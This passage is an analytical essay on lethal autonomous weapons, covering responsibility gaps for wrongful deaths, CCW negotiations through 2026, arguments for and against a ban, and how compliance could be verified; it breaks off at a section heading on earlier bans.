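Simpson and Müller accept that some wrongful deaths will leave nobody to blame, and argue that this can be permissible. They start with the example of a bridge that collapses. If someone drove a 7-ton truck over it when it was marked for 5 tons, the driver is to blame. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood brought it down, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

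One proposal would hold autonomous weapons to a tolerance level, meaning the reliability that a product must have. For some products, a single failure does not show whether the product meets that level. If a malaria drug may cause hallucinations in no more than 1 patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient does not show whether the drug exceeds the limit. An autonomous weapon is similar. Public authorities would set its tolerance level and license it, engineers would build it to that standard, and commanders would use it within stated limits. Each would be to blame for failing at their own task. If nobody failed and the weapon still killed a civilian, the death would be tragic but nobody would be to blame.

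Simpson and Müller set two conditions that limit how many such deaths they would allow. The weapon must expose civilians to less risk than an army of people would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. They compare such a weapon to a dam that protects a valley from floods. The dam could burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers gain if their overall risk of drowning falls.

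This reply deals with the bus better than the others do, but an average can hide unequal risks. Simpson and Müller themselves object to policies that reduce total deaths by putting a minority in more danger. A classifier that tends to confuse buses with troop carriers could have this effect. The figures below are invented.

| | Risk of wrongful death with soldiers | Risk with machines | Deaths with soldiers | Deaths with machines |
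|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 people who never take the bus | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 90,000 | 90 | 10 |
| 100,000 bus passengers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 10 | 40 |
| Everyone | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 100 | 50 |

The machines halve the number of deaths, but they make the bus passengers four times as likely to die. By Simpson and Müller's own reasoning, the army could not justify this to the passengers. It would have to test the weapon's error rate for each group it might endanger, as well as overall.

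Another difficulty is who sets the tolerance level. A bridge inspector usually works for the public that crosses the bridge, but the people a weapon endangers mostly live in another country and have no say in how reliable it has to be. Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold badly governed states to account, but a government at war is unlikely to let foreign inspectors test its drones.

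### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2013) propose that a person of high rank, such as a president or a general, sign a "blank check" before autonomous weapons are deployed. The signer would accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons did, so that someone would always be responsible.

Sparrow objected that it would be unfair to blame a commander for a machine's decisions. Champagne and Tonkens answer that it is fair if the commander has freely agreed to it, as a ship's captain accepts blame for the crew's errors as part of the job. They add that a commander who expected to be punished would insist on careful testing, and that if nobody was willing to accept the blame, the army should not use the weapons. They do not endorse autonomous weapons.

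They acknowledge the objection that moral responsibility for a killing requires some causal link to it, and they suggest giving up this requirement. But if a general agreed in advance to go to prison for every murder in Berlin next year, a court that sent him there would still be punishing an innocent man. The general who signs for the drones usually also orders their use, so he does have a causal link to the deaths. Whether he deserves punishment then depends on whether the order was wrong, and in the bus case it was not.

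The proposal works better as a job requirement than as a way to decide who is guilty. An official who must explain every wrongful strike in public and resign after too many has a good reason to be careful. Prison is harder to justify. The Gradient recounts the philosopher John Danaher's worry that people who want to punish someone for what a robot did may turn on a scapegoat. A signed form could make a scapegoat easier to find.

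### The bus under five forms of responsibility

Moral blame is only one way of being answerable. The law offers several others, and they require different things.

| Form | What it requires | The bus case as described | A change that could alter the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Somebody acted wrongly | Nobody did | The commander ignored a warning about buses |
| Criminal guilt | A person committed a crime with the required state of mind | No crime | The commander meant to kill the passengers |
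| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed crimes, and a superior who knew or should have known failed to prevent or punish them | No crime by a subordinate | Operators deliberately sent drones after buses and their superior did nothing |
| State responsibility | Conduct attributable to a state broke its international obligations | Probably no breach | The army skipped a feasible precaution |
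| Compensation | Depends on the scheme; some require no fault | Possible | The state has agreed to pay for every such death |

No one is criminally liable in the bus case, mainly because the war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent. Courts have sometimes convicted people for recklessness, but using a well-tested weapon on a road that civilians have been warned to avoid is not reckless. A soldier who honestly mistook the bus for a troop carrier and fired would not be liable either.

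Command responsibility holds a superior responsible for failing to deal with crimes by subordinates, not for everything that goes wrong under his command. Oimann notes that some lawyers think the doctrine cannot cover autonomous weapons, because a machine does not act consciously and so cannot commit the crime the doctrine requires. The commander can still be guilty because of his own decision to launch the weapon.

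A state answers for what its armed forces do, so it can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. But it must have broken a rule, and the rules of distinction and precautions do not forbid every honest mistake. According to *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, the British government sees no gap in how the law of war applies to autonomy in weapons. That may well be true, but even if the rules apply fully to the drone that hit the bus, the strike may not have broken them.

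Compensation is the easiest of the five to provide. Simpson and Müller note that a drug company may owe money to a patient harmed by a side effect even though it was right to sell the drug. Governments or manufacturers could likewise owe money for every civilian whom an autonomous weapon kills by mistake. States can also pay without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on the airliner that the Vincennes had shot down.

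Oimann objects that such payments do not satisfy people's wish to see the guilty punished. But if nobody is guilty, there is nobody the law should punish. The families could still get money, an explanation and an apology, and a rule requiring payment would give governments a financial reason to reduce errors.

The answers change if it happens again. Suppose investigators find that the classifier often mistakes buses of that model for troop carriers. A commander who then sends the same drone to a road with buses on it acts recklessly and deserves blame, perhaps a criminal conviction. But this depends on somebody finding out about the first bus. If the drone sent back no video and the army did not investigate, the tenth mistake could look as innocent as the first. Choosing not to investigate would then be a reason for blame too.

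### Whether fewer deaths would answer the objection

Suppose the weapons pass Heller's test and kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. In a given campaign, soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians, and somebody would be to blame for 30 of these deaths. Machines would wrongly kill 50, and nobody would be to blame for any of them. Soldiers would then cause 70 deaths for which nobody is to blame, 20 more than machines would. Patrick Taylor Smith, another philosopher in Oimann's survey, makes the general point that human soldiers also cause deaths for which nobody answers.

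With different numbers, the machines could leave more deaths for which nobody is to blame. If somebody were to blame for 60 of the 100 deaths in the soldiers' campaign, nobody would be to blame for only 40. Choosing soldiers for this reason would still mean letting 50 more people die so that courts could punish someone for 60 of the killings, and few of the civilians at risk would choose that.

Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but argues that these gaps need not be a problem. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap that isn't a problem makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. He may be right about what the words mean, but a responsibility gap can still be less bad than 50 more deaths.

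Accountability also affects how many people die. Commanders who know that nobody will blame them have less reason to test a weapon or keep it away from towns, and the 50 deaths could become 150. Sparrow gave this as one reason for his first premise, and it is still a good one. It supports punishing negligence and requiring records, both of which are possible with autonomous weapons, and it supports a ban if armies will do neither.

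Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons would not be acceptable merely because they killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. He points out that a soldier who negligently killed two civilians for every ten enemy fighters could not excuse himself by saying that others kill three. He argues that the standard may have to be perfection when innocent lives are at stake. He also argues that the weapons would not become acceptable if civilians preferred them to soldiers, because an army that offers only these two dangers is in effect coercing civilians.

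The point about coercion is fair, and civilians' preferences do not excuse an unjust attack. But the comparison with the negligent soldier assumes negligence. The law of war requires soldiers to take feasible precautions, not to be perfect, and few people think it wrong to send careful soldiers into battle because some will make honest mistakes. It is hard to see why an army may send these soldiers but not a machine that makes fewer such mistakes.

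### Acting for the right reasons

Some philosophers object to autonomous weapons even if responsibility is clear and the machines make few mistakes. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that nobody can write down moral reasoning as a set of rules, and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing. If two soldiers shoot the same lawful target, one to protect his comrades and the other because he enjoys killing, many people would say that the second acted wrongly. On this view, a machine that shot the same target would be acting for no moral reason at all.

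The Gradient replies that the first claim relies on an outdated picture of AI, since neural networks learn from examples and need no written rules. The second claim is harder to answer with better technology. But having no reasons is different from having bad ones. A guided missile has no reasons either, and people judge the officer who fired it by his or her reasons. The same seems to hold for a commander who sends a drone, at least while the drone is only a tool.

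In *Autonomous Killer Drones*, Nikil Mukerji (2016) rejects Sparrow's argument but reaches the same conclusion from a simpler principle, that only beings capable of responsibility should make morally significant choices. His argument doesn't require finding a culprit for each death, but it does depend on whether the drone, rather than the commander, chose to attack the bus.

### Respect for the people killed

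Sparrow's 2016 article relies on the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's principle that we must treat people as persons in anything we intentionally do to them, even in war. A soldier who asks whether someone is a combatant recognises that this person might have a right not to be attacked. Sparrow argues that when a machine picks the target, in some sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

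Sparrow sees the weakness in this argument. If the machine is a tool, the commander decides, and armies already use weapons whose users do not know exactly whom they will kill. A missile officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 km away seldom knows who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Sparrow therefore turns to the attitude an attack expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no pain, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for the dead. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, which he takes as evidence that many people see such a death as degrading.

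A published reply, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. It adds that when an army may send soldiers, sending autonomous weapons instead is consistent with respect if the army could expect them to kill fewer civilians. This argument is persuasive for civilians, who gain more from staying alive than from the dignity of being attacked by a human. It is less persuasive for enemy soldiers, because the weapons are meant to kill them.

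Simpson and Müller expect the revulsion to fade as people get used to robots, as it did with self-checkout machines. They also note that people today regard artillery as no more disrespectful than killing face to face. They may be right, but people's acceptance of self-checkout machines is weak evidence of how they will feel about being hunted by a drone. Sparrow answers this kind of doubt with the example of chemical weapons, which many people once thought legitimate. He thinks a treaty against autonomous weapons could establish a convention in the same way.

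## What a ban would forbid and where negotiations stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, but they disagree about whether they need the kind of treaty Sparrow has in mind and what it should forbid. The strictest proposal would ban guns that have defended warships for decades, while the loosest would still let armies use drones that search for and attack people.

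### Five proposals and four weapons

The broadest ban, which follows from Klincewicz's conclusion, would cover every autonomous weapon. A narrower ban would cover only weapons that target people and weapons with effects their users cannot predict.

The two-tier approach combines the narrower ban with restrictions on all other autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) puts this approach in treaty language, which would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and weapons whose target profile represents people in some other way. Armies could use the rest only against targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC also wants limits on where, for how long and on what scale they operate.

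States could instead adopt a non-binding code that recommends limits, or rely on the existing law of war, which forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians but has no special rules for autonomy. In the table, "allowed" means only that a proposal adds no prohibition. The law of war would still apply to every attack.

| | Ship's missile defence | Drone with terminal guidance | Drone that hunts vehicles in an area | Drone that hunts people |
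|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all autonomous weapons | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ban on weapons that target people or act unpredictably | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed where users can predict its effects | Forbidden |
| ICRC's two-tier approach | Allowed within limits | Allowed | Allowed within limits, against tanks but not ordinary trucks | Forbidden |
| Non-binding code | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with advice on limits | Allowed, with advice on limits |
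| Existing law only | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the place and the weapon | Depends on the place and the weapon |

The ICRC would restrict drones that hunt vehicles to targets that are military by nature, because other targets can change status before the drone finds them. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon, whereas a tank remains a military target. The rule would have forbidden the Russian drone that searched for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia and the reported test near Bakhmut, where the developers set their drones to destroy whatever they found.

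Predictability is harder to turn into a rule. The same drone may be predictable on a military supply road and unpredictable in a city. Testers may know how often a classifier makes mistakes without knowing which vehicles it will misidentify. A treaty would have to specify how much uncertainty is acceptable.

The ICRC's approach differs most from existing law on autonomous drones that target people. Suppose an army sends one over an enemy trench many kilometres from the nearest village. Under existing law, a commander could argue that the attack was lawful because only soldiers were there. The ICRC's proposed treaty would forbid it anyway. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not put protected people at serious risk, because some of the soldiers in the trench may be wounded or trying to surrender. A defender of autonomous weapons could answer that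 artillery also endangers these soldiers, and that its crew cannot see who is surrendering either. That comparison does not address the ICRC's other concern, that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of the weapons.

### When a guided drone counts as autonomous

Every proposal allows terminal guidance, but a machine with terminal guidance can also have a mode in which it finds its own targets. The United States (2020) gave the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. Under American policy, the missile is semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a particular tank, but autonomous if the operator sends it to find one.

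In September 2026, the experts who discuss these weapons under the CCW agreed on a definition based on what a system can do. Their chairman, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, explained in a session transcribed by the UN that neither the designers' purpose nor the weapon's main function matters. On that reading, a drone with a hunting mode could count as autonomous even on flights where an operator picks the target.

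He also distinguished a category of targets, within which the weapon selects what to attack, from a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon sent against such a group seems to fall outside the definition. The American directive makes almost the same exception, and in both cases it is unclear whether the exception still applies if the formation scatters.

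### From the first talks to the September text

After informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, the parties to the CCW set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017. At a review conference in 2021, they could agree only to keep talking. Fortune (2021) reported that the American representative called this "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out.

In 2023, the parties gave the experts the more definite task of formulating elements of an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature", so the experts could draft rules without deciding whether they would be binding. That October, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC called for a binding treaty by 2026. By March 2026, In den Bosch was saying that states would realistically miss that deadline, according to ThePrint.

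The group's *Rolling text* (2025), its December draft, has two tiers. The first prohibits the use of weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and of any weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. Under the second, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over other weapons. They could do this by limiting the targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and by making sure a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human involvement. Unlike the ICRC's first tier, the draft's prohibitions forbid little or nothing that existing law allows, and they do not cover a drone merely because it targets people.

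The experts adopted a weaker version by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. It contains the new definition, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and states that people cannot transfer accountability to a machine. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final version does not mention design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

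It also lacks the earlier prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. Brazil and the ICRC regretted this omission at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the omission does not release any state from its duties. But it suggests that some governments would accept little even in a non-binding text.

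In den Bosch also removed an earlier draft's paragraph telling states to refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. He explained at the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) session of 3 September that some delegations rejected the verb "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" could have weakened duties that states already had.

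Governments interpret even the adopted text differently. France and Spain think it preserves the two-tier approach, whereas Cuba complained that it does not. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and does not require constant human control over a weapon.

### What governments and campaigners want

Russia made the clearest case against new rules at the preparatory meeting. It argued that the law of war already applies in full and that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with it, so it sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. It agrees that people must control the weapons but thinks each state should decide how. It also wants all discussion to stay within the CCW.

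The United States argued that the work was unfinished and asked for several years of meetings, with more sessions each year and separate groups for legal and technical problems. It wants the experts to spell out how existing rules apply, and states to share voluntarily how they follow them. This could produce useful guidance, since the text is still vague on matters such as when an updated weapon needs a new legal review. It would also postpone any binding rule for years.

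In a short statement, Israel welcomed the September text but stressed that the text does not prejudge what form any rules should take. It gave no further reasons. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, later listed Israel, the United States and Russia as opponents of treaty negotiations.

China said it supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report from The Guardian, lists China among the states that in November supported or were open to a new protocol (a treaty attached to the CCW). China did not say in September which weapons a protocol should forbid, so it is hard to tell how much its openness matters.

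India wanted more time for discussion. It worries that rules could hold back legitimate research and stigmatise new technology, and it pointed out that states face different threats. It would also like governments to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home.

Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua. It depends heavily on drones, but most of its AI-guided strikes use terminal guidance, which every proposal in the table allows, and its defence ministry already restricts full autonomy in the last stage of an attack.

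Seven states formally proposed treaty negotiations before the November conference: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Austria argued in September that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Mexico wanted stronger provisions on predictability, traceability and bias. Panama suggested that the experts meet for no more than five days if they were given only another mandate for discussion.

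The ICRC agreed that the time for discussion was over. Its delegate said the experts' old mandate was finished and urged states to settle the missing prohibitions during treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition argued that one year would be enough to negotiate a treaty and that starting mattered more than the choice of forum.

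Some governments fall between these camps. Singapore also hopes for binding rules but said a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have the most advanced weapons. Antena 3 describes European states as open to a protocol but also lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of binding law. France itself said in September that it could support treaty negotiations but would work towards any mandate that everyone accepted.

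### The Seventh Review Conference

In October 2026, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. About 100 countries then supported binding rules at the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so voting for one commits a government to little, and this one left some questions about the instrument's form open.

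The conference was due to end on 20 November but continued until nearly five the next morning. Infocom reported that, according to diplomats, Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the organisers to cancel some formal sessions. A similar dispute prevented the parties from reviewing how well the convention's existing protocols were working. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the Americans had looked for a compromise.

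Delegations spent much of the last night discussing a few words. Some would not accept a mandate to "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", as the conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The new mandate requires the experts to work through 2027 and 2028. Anews reports that they must develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, along with other possible measures. In 2028, they are to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. They must decide by consensus.

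The parties did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding or which weapons it will forbid. Thöni expects the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate. That focus is more helpful to governments that want to explain existing law than to the ICRC, whose proposed ban on weapons that target people would go beyond that law.

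In 2023 states asked the experts only for elements of an instrument, and they have now asked for the instrument itself. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, complained that states had merely agreed to talk for a fourteenth year, which is slightly unfair given that change. But the experts could fulfil the new mandate by writing a non-binding code, which would allow all four weapons in the table.

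### The consensus rule and the ways around it

The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. By September, 70 of them supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. That would have been a majority in an ordinary vote, but it could not override Russia's objection. The consensus rule also affects the wording long before a final decision, because a chairman who wants any text to be agreed has to remove whatever the least willing state refuses to accept.

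Consensus also has an advantage, because governments that would never join a process in which others could outvote them still come to Geneva. The definition they agreed on in September has the support of the United States, Russia and China. South Africa wants treaty negotiations but warned against moving them elsewhere, because competing forums could deepen the divisions.

Article 8 of the convention offers a partial way around the rule. A state can send the UN secretary-general a written proposal for a new protocol. The secretary-general then asks the other parties, and if at least 65 of the 128 agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all countries. The 70 supporters would be enough. However, Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so an opponent that attended could claim a veto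 at the end.

States could avoid the veto by negotiating outside the CCW. A majority in the General Assembly could call a conference that decides by vote. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, the Assembly adopted the same text by vote a few days later. Willing governments could also negotiate among themselves, as some did for the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions.

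On either route, supporters could start from the September text, restore what opponents removed and add the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. They would still have to agree on a definition, the limits for permitted weapons and some way to check compliance. The treaty would take effect once enough governments had signed and ratified it, and it would bind only the states that joined. Russia, the United States and Israel could not block it, but they could refuse to join.

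## Whether a ban would be safer than regulated use

Klincewicz concludes that armies should never deploy autonomous weapons, because nobody can make them safe enough. This follows only if armies would keep to such a rule and the weapons they used instead would do less harm, and he argues for neither claim. He sets aside long-term objections to autonomous weapons partly because those objections don't address the danger that an enemy will perfect the weapons first, a risk he thinks few people would accept. His own proposal doesn't address that danger either, since an army that gives up autonomous weapons avoids the risk that somebody will hijack them but may still face an enemy that has kept its own.

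A ban could reduce or increase civilian deaths, depending on what the army uses instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that autonomous drones hunting for vehicles would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign. If a ban makes the army switch to drones with terminal guidance, which would wrongly kill 60, it saves 40 lives. If the army falls back on artillery, which would wrongly kill 150, the ban leads to 50 more deaths.

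A ship under attack from several missiles has no good replacement for its automatic guns, and banning them would spare few civilians. An army that gives up drones that search a city for targets on their own has more alternatives, because terminal guidance and fibre-optic links already let people choose targets despite jamming, though these methods need more operators than autonomous drones do.

### The case for a ban

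Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that the law of war already requires a person to decide on each killing. His case does not depend on how many people the weapons would kill. For example, under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a civilian counts as taking a direct part in the fighting only if his act is likely to cause enough harm, causes it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Applying these tests takes judgement about causes and intentions. An officer may delegate the authority to kill to a subordinate, who can be held responsible for using it, as a machine cannot.

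Asaro argues that even if software could tell civilians from fighters better than any soldier, armies should use it only to advise soldiers, which would give them the benefit without giving up human judgement. This works when there is a radio link and time to think. It does not help against a salvo of missiles, and Asaro would let negotiators discuss exemptions for missile defences. He also accepts that a badly trained person who approves a stream of targets may be no better than an automaton, so he wants decision-makers to have enough time, training and information.

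Human Rights Watch adds that autonomous weapons would reduce people to data points and would probably discriminate, because developers' biases can affect the design and the training data. Testers could look for discrimination by measuring error rates for different groups, but no test can settle whether being killed by a machine is an insult to human dignity.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries more about the weapons becoming cheap. He helped organise an open letter that AI researchers published in 2015, and more than 3,700 of them had signed it by 2018. *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018) summarises the letter's argument: if any major power pushed ahead with the weapons, an arms race would be virtually inevitable, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough to spread from armies to anyone who wanted them. They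 would be ideal for assassinations, for subduing populations and for killing members of a particular ethnic group. Russell has since pointed out that if the weapons need no operators, one person could launch a very large number of them, which would make them weapons of mass destruction.

Ganascia and colleagues doubted the letter's claim that such weapons were feasible within years, and thought nobody could assemble the images needed to train a machine to recognise members of a group. The letter was right about the timing, since Russia deployed the V2U less than ten years later. The objection about recognition is still partly valid, because software that finds propane tanks cannot tell who belongs to an ethnic group. But a dictator who wants to terrorise a district may not care if the weapons misidentify people. A treaty could not stop every such buyer from assembling a few drones, though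 it might stop large companies from making millions of them.

### The case against a ban

The American law professors Anderson and Waxman argue in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that a ban would fail because autonomy arrives in small steps. They imagine a robot scout that points out armed men to an operator, who decides whether to fire. A later version fires unless the operator vetoes the attack, and the next requires the operator's approval only when it predicts too much harm to civilians. In their view, states would never agree on which version to forbid.

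Anderson and Waxman also expect the states most likely to use the weapons to stay out of a treaty or break it. An autonomous weapon that ignores civilians is much easier to build than a lawful one. Law-abiding armies would therefore face unlawful weapons first, and might need fast automatic defences against them. On Lawfare, the two professors called a pre-emptive ban "unnecessary and dangerous".

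They think a ban would also do humanitarian harm. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they wrote that nobody can say how far automation might reduce the harm of war, but that it would be wrong not to seek whatever reduction is possible. If a treaty also banned research, nobody would ever learn how much harm automation could have prevented. They reject Asaro's principle that only people may decide to kill. In their view, how reliably the weapon or soldier behaves is what matters morally.

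Asaro replies that no technology is inevitable. Electric cars had existed for a century when he wrote, yet few people thought a switch to them was inevitable. He argues that if each small step makes the next look acceptable, that is a reason to draw a clear line early.

Events have supported each side on some points. Autonomy did arrive in steps in Ukraine, where drones that could follow a chosen target came before drones that could find one. But in September 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed on a definition, which Anderson and Waxman had thought unattainable.

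Anderson and Waxman wanted governments to review their own weapons strictly and share what they learned, rather than negotiate a treaty, so that common standards could develop with the technology. The Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, similarly proposed a manual on how the law of war applies. This approach depends on openness, and Anderson and Waxman urged the United States to resist its habit of secrecy. The Pentagon's silence about its special reviews suggests that the habit persists. A fair comparison with a ban would therefore allow for failures of regulation as well as violations of the ban.

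The American government made a humanitarian case in a paper for the Geneva talks, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018). Its examples included munitions that disarm themselves, better information about where civilians are, and software that picks out targets more accurately. The government urged states to encourage such innovation instead of stigmatising it. Only some of these examples count against a ban, because a shell can disarm itself and a map can show where civilians are without any machine choosing what to attack.

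Vincent Müller went further in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016), arguing that autonomous weapons would probably reduce suffering and would not make war more likely than remotely controlled weapons already do. That comparison is a good one, because a ban on autonomy would leave remotely controlled weapons in place. Müller also expected autonomous weapons to make it easier to hold people to account for war crimes, but that would require records, which drones without a radio link may not leave.

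The risk of hacking may not justify a ban by itself. Dombrovszki (2021) notes in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that hackers could also take over self-driving cars, yet few people want to stop developing those. He adds that the weapons would operate only in militarised zones, where they would be unlikely to endanger civilians. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia show that we cannot assume this. Interviewed in Davey's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (2016), Asaro sees a deeper difference between cars and weapons, because designers build cars to keep people safe, whereas every weapon is meant to do harm. A car's manufacturer may also have to pay for an accident, but a civilian whom a weapon wrongly attacks has no real legal recourse.

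It is unclear which side should have to prove its case. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that the burden differs from issue to issue, and that supporters of a universal ban have not yet met theirs.

### Two states that would both prefer a ban

Even a ban that both sides want can fail if neither can tell whether the other is complying. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that no outside authority can force states to honour an arms control agreement, so they generally rely on the threat of responding in kind. They can't carry out that threat unless they detect the violation.

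Suppose two rival states, A and B, have agreed not to build drones that hunt for people. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to them, with A's value first. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A cheats | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both states would rather keep the ban (a payoff of 6 each) than have drones on both sides (3 each). But if nobody can detect cheating, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the other complies, and 3 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and end up with 3 each.

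Now suppose that each state has a probability d of detecting the other's cheating in time to build the drones too. A state that cheats on a compliant rival gets 3 if the rival finds out and 8 if it does not, an average of

8(1 − d) + 3d = 8 − 5d.

Complying is worth 6, so it is the better choice if d is above 40%.

This assumes that each state trusts the other to comply. If A thinks B will cheat with probability q, complying is worth 6(1 − q) + 3dq to A on average, and cheating is worth (8 − 5d)(1 − q) + 3q. The more A suspects B, the higher the chance of detecting cheating has to be for A to do better by complying.

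| Chance of detection | Average value of cheating on a compliant rival | When complying is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | Never |
| 40% | 6 | Never; equal if the rival is certain to comply |
| 50% | 5.5 | If the rival's chance of cheating is below 25% |
| 70% | 4.5 | If it is below about 63% |
| 90% | 3.5 | If it is below about 89% |

A 50% chance of detecting violations is enough for states that mostly trust each other, but those states need a ban least. Bitter enemies would need the chance of detection to be much closer to certainty.

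Drones may be easier to control than this suggests, because a cheater's advantage might not last. Once the cheater used its drones in battle, the other side could load similar software onto drones it already had. If this reduced the value of undetected cheating from 8 to 6.5, a 15% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating between states that trusted each other.

The example also assumes that both states want the ban. A country with far fewer soldiers than its enemy may see autonomous drones as its best hope, and would rather that both sides have them than that neither does. Better inspections would not persuade such a country to accept a ban.

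### What inspectors could check

Violations of a ban could be hard to detect. As Hindustan Times notes, a drone that follows a target chosen by an operator and one that chooses its own can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the final decision. In most cases, as in Zaporizhzhia, evidence of that difference would be found only in wreckage after a strike, and a state that meant to cheat would presumably encrypt its drones' software.

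Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem after a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the solution, a detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. Experts on both sides could check such a measurement. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI, because researchers cannot yet examine a neural network and reach conclusions that all experts would accept. Software is also easy to replace, so an inspector who found only permitted programs would not know what a technician loaded after the inspection.

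*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more hopeful about verifying treaties on AI in general. It examines three types of nuclear treaty and reports no known major failures in the strongest widely used inspection system for each, although weaker earlier systems had failed significantly. But its optimism covers only AI development that uses enormous computing power, which a drone with a cheap minicomputer does not need.

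In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks instead of weapons. States would have to be able to show that a person had ordered each attack.

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the order to attack and the time.
2. A computer calculates a short code from this record. Changing any part of the record would change the code.
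3. The state keeps the record secret but gives the code to an international organisation.
4. If someone later questions the attack, the state hands over the record and inspectors calculate the code again. If it matches, nobody has altered the record since the state submitted the code.

The code does not prove that the original record was true. A state could insert a false order before calculating the code, or keep a second fleet of drones that record nothing. Inspectors would also have to work out which drone carried out which attack, often from fragments. A government at war might refuse to hand over records that could reveal where its operators are. The logs would be most useful to a state that had followed the rules and wanted to prove it. They would also help an army investigate its own mistakes.

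A treaty could instead require a feature that inspectors can see, such as an antenna or a fibre linking every attack drone with a camera to an operator. This would make drones like those sent to Zaporizhzhia easy to identify, but an antenna does not prove that anyone is using it.

### How earlier bans have fared

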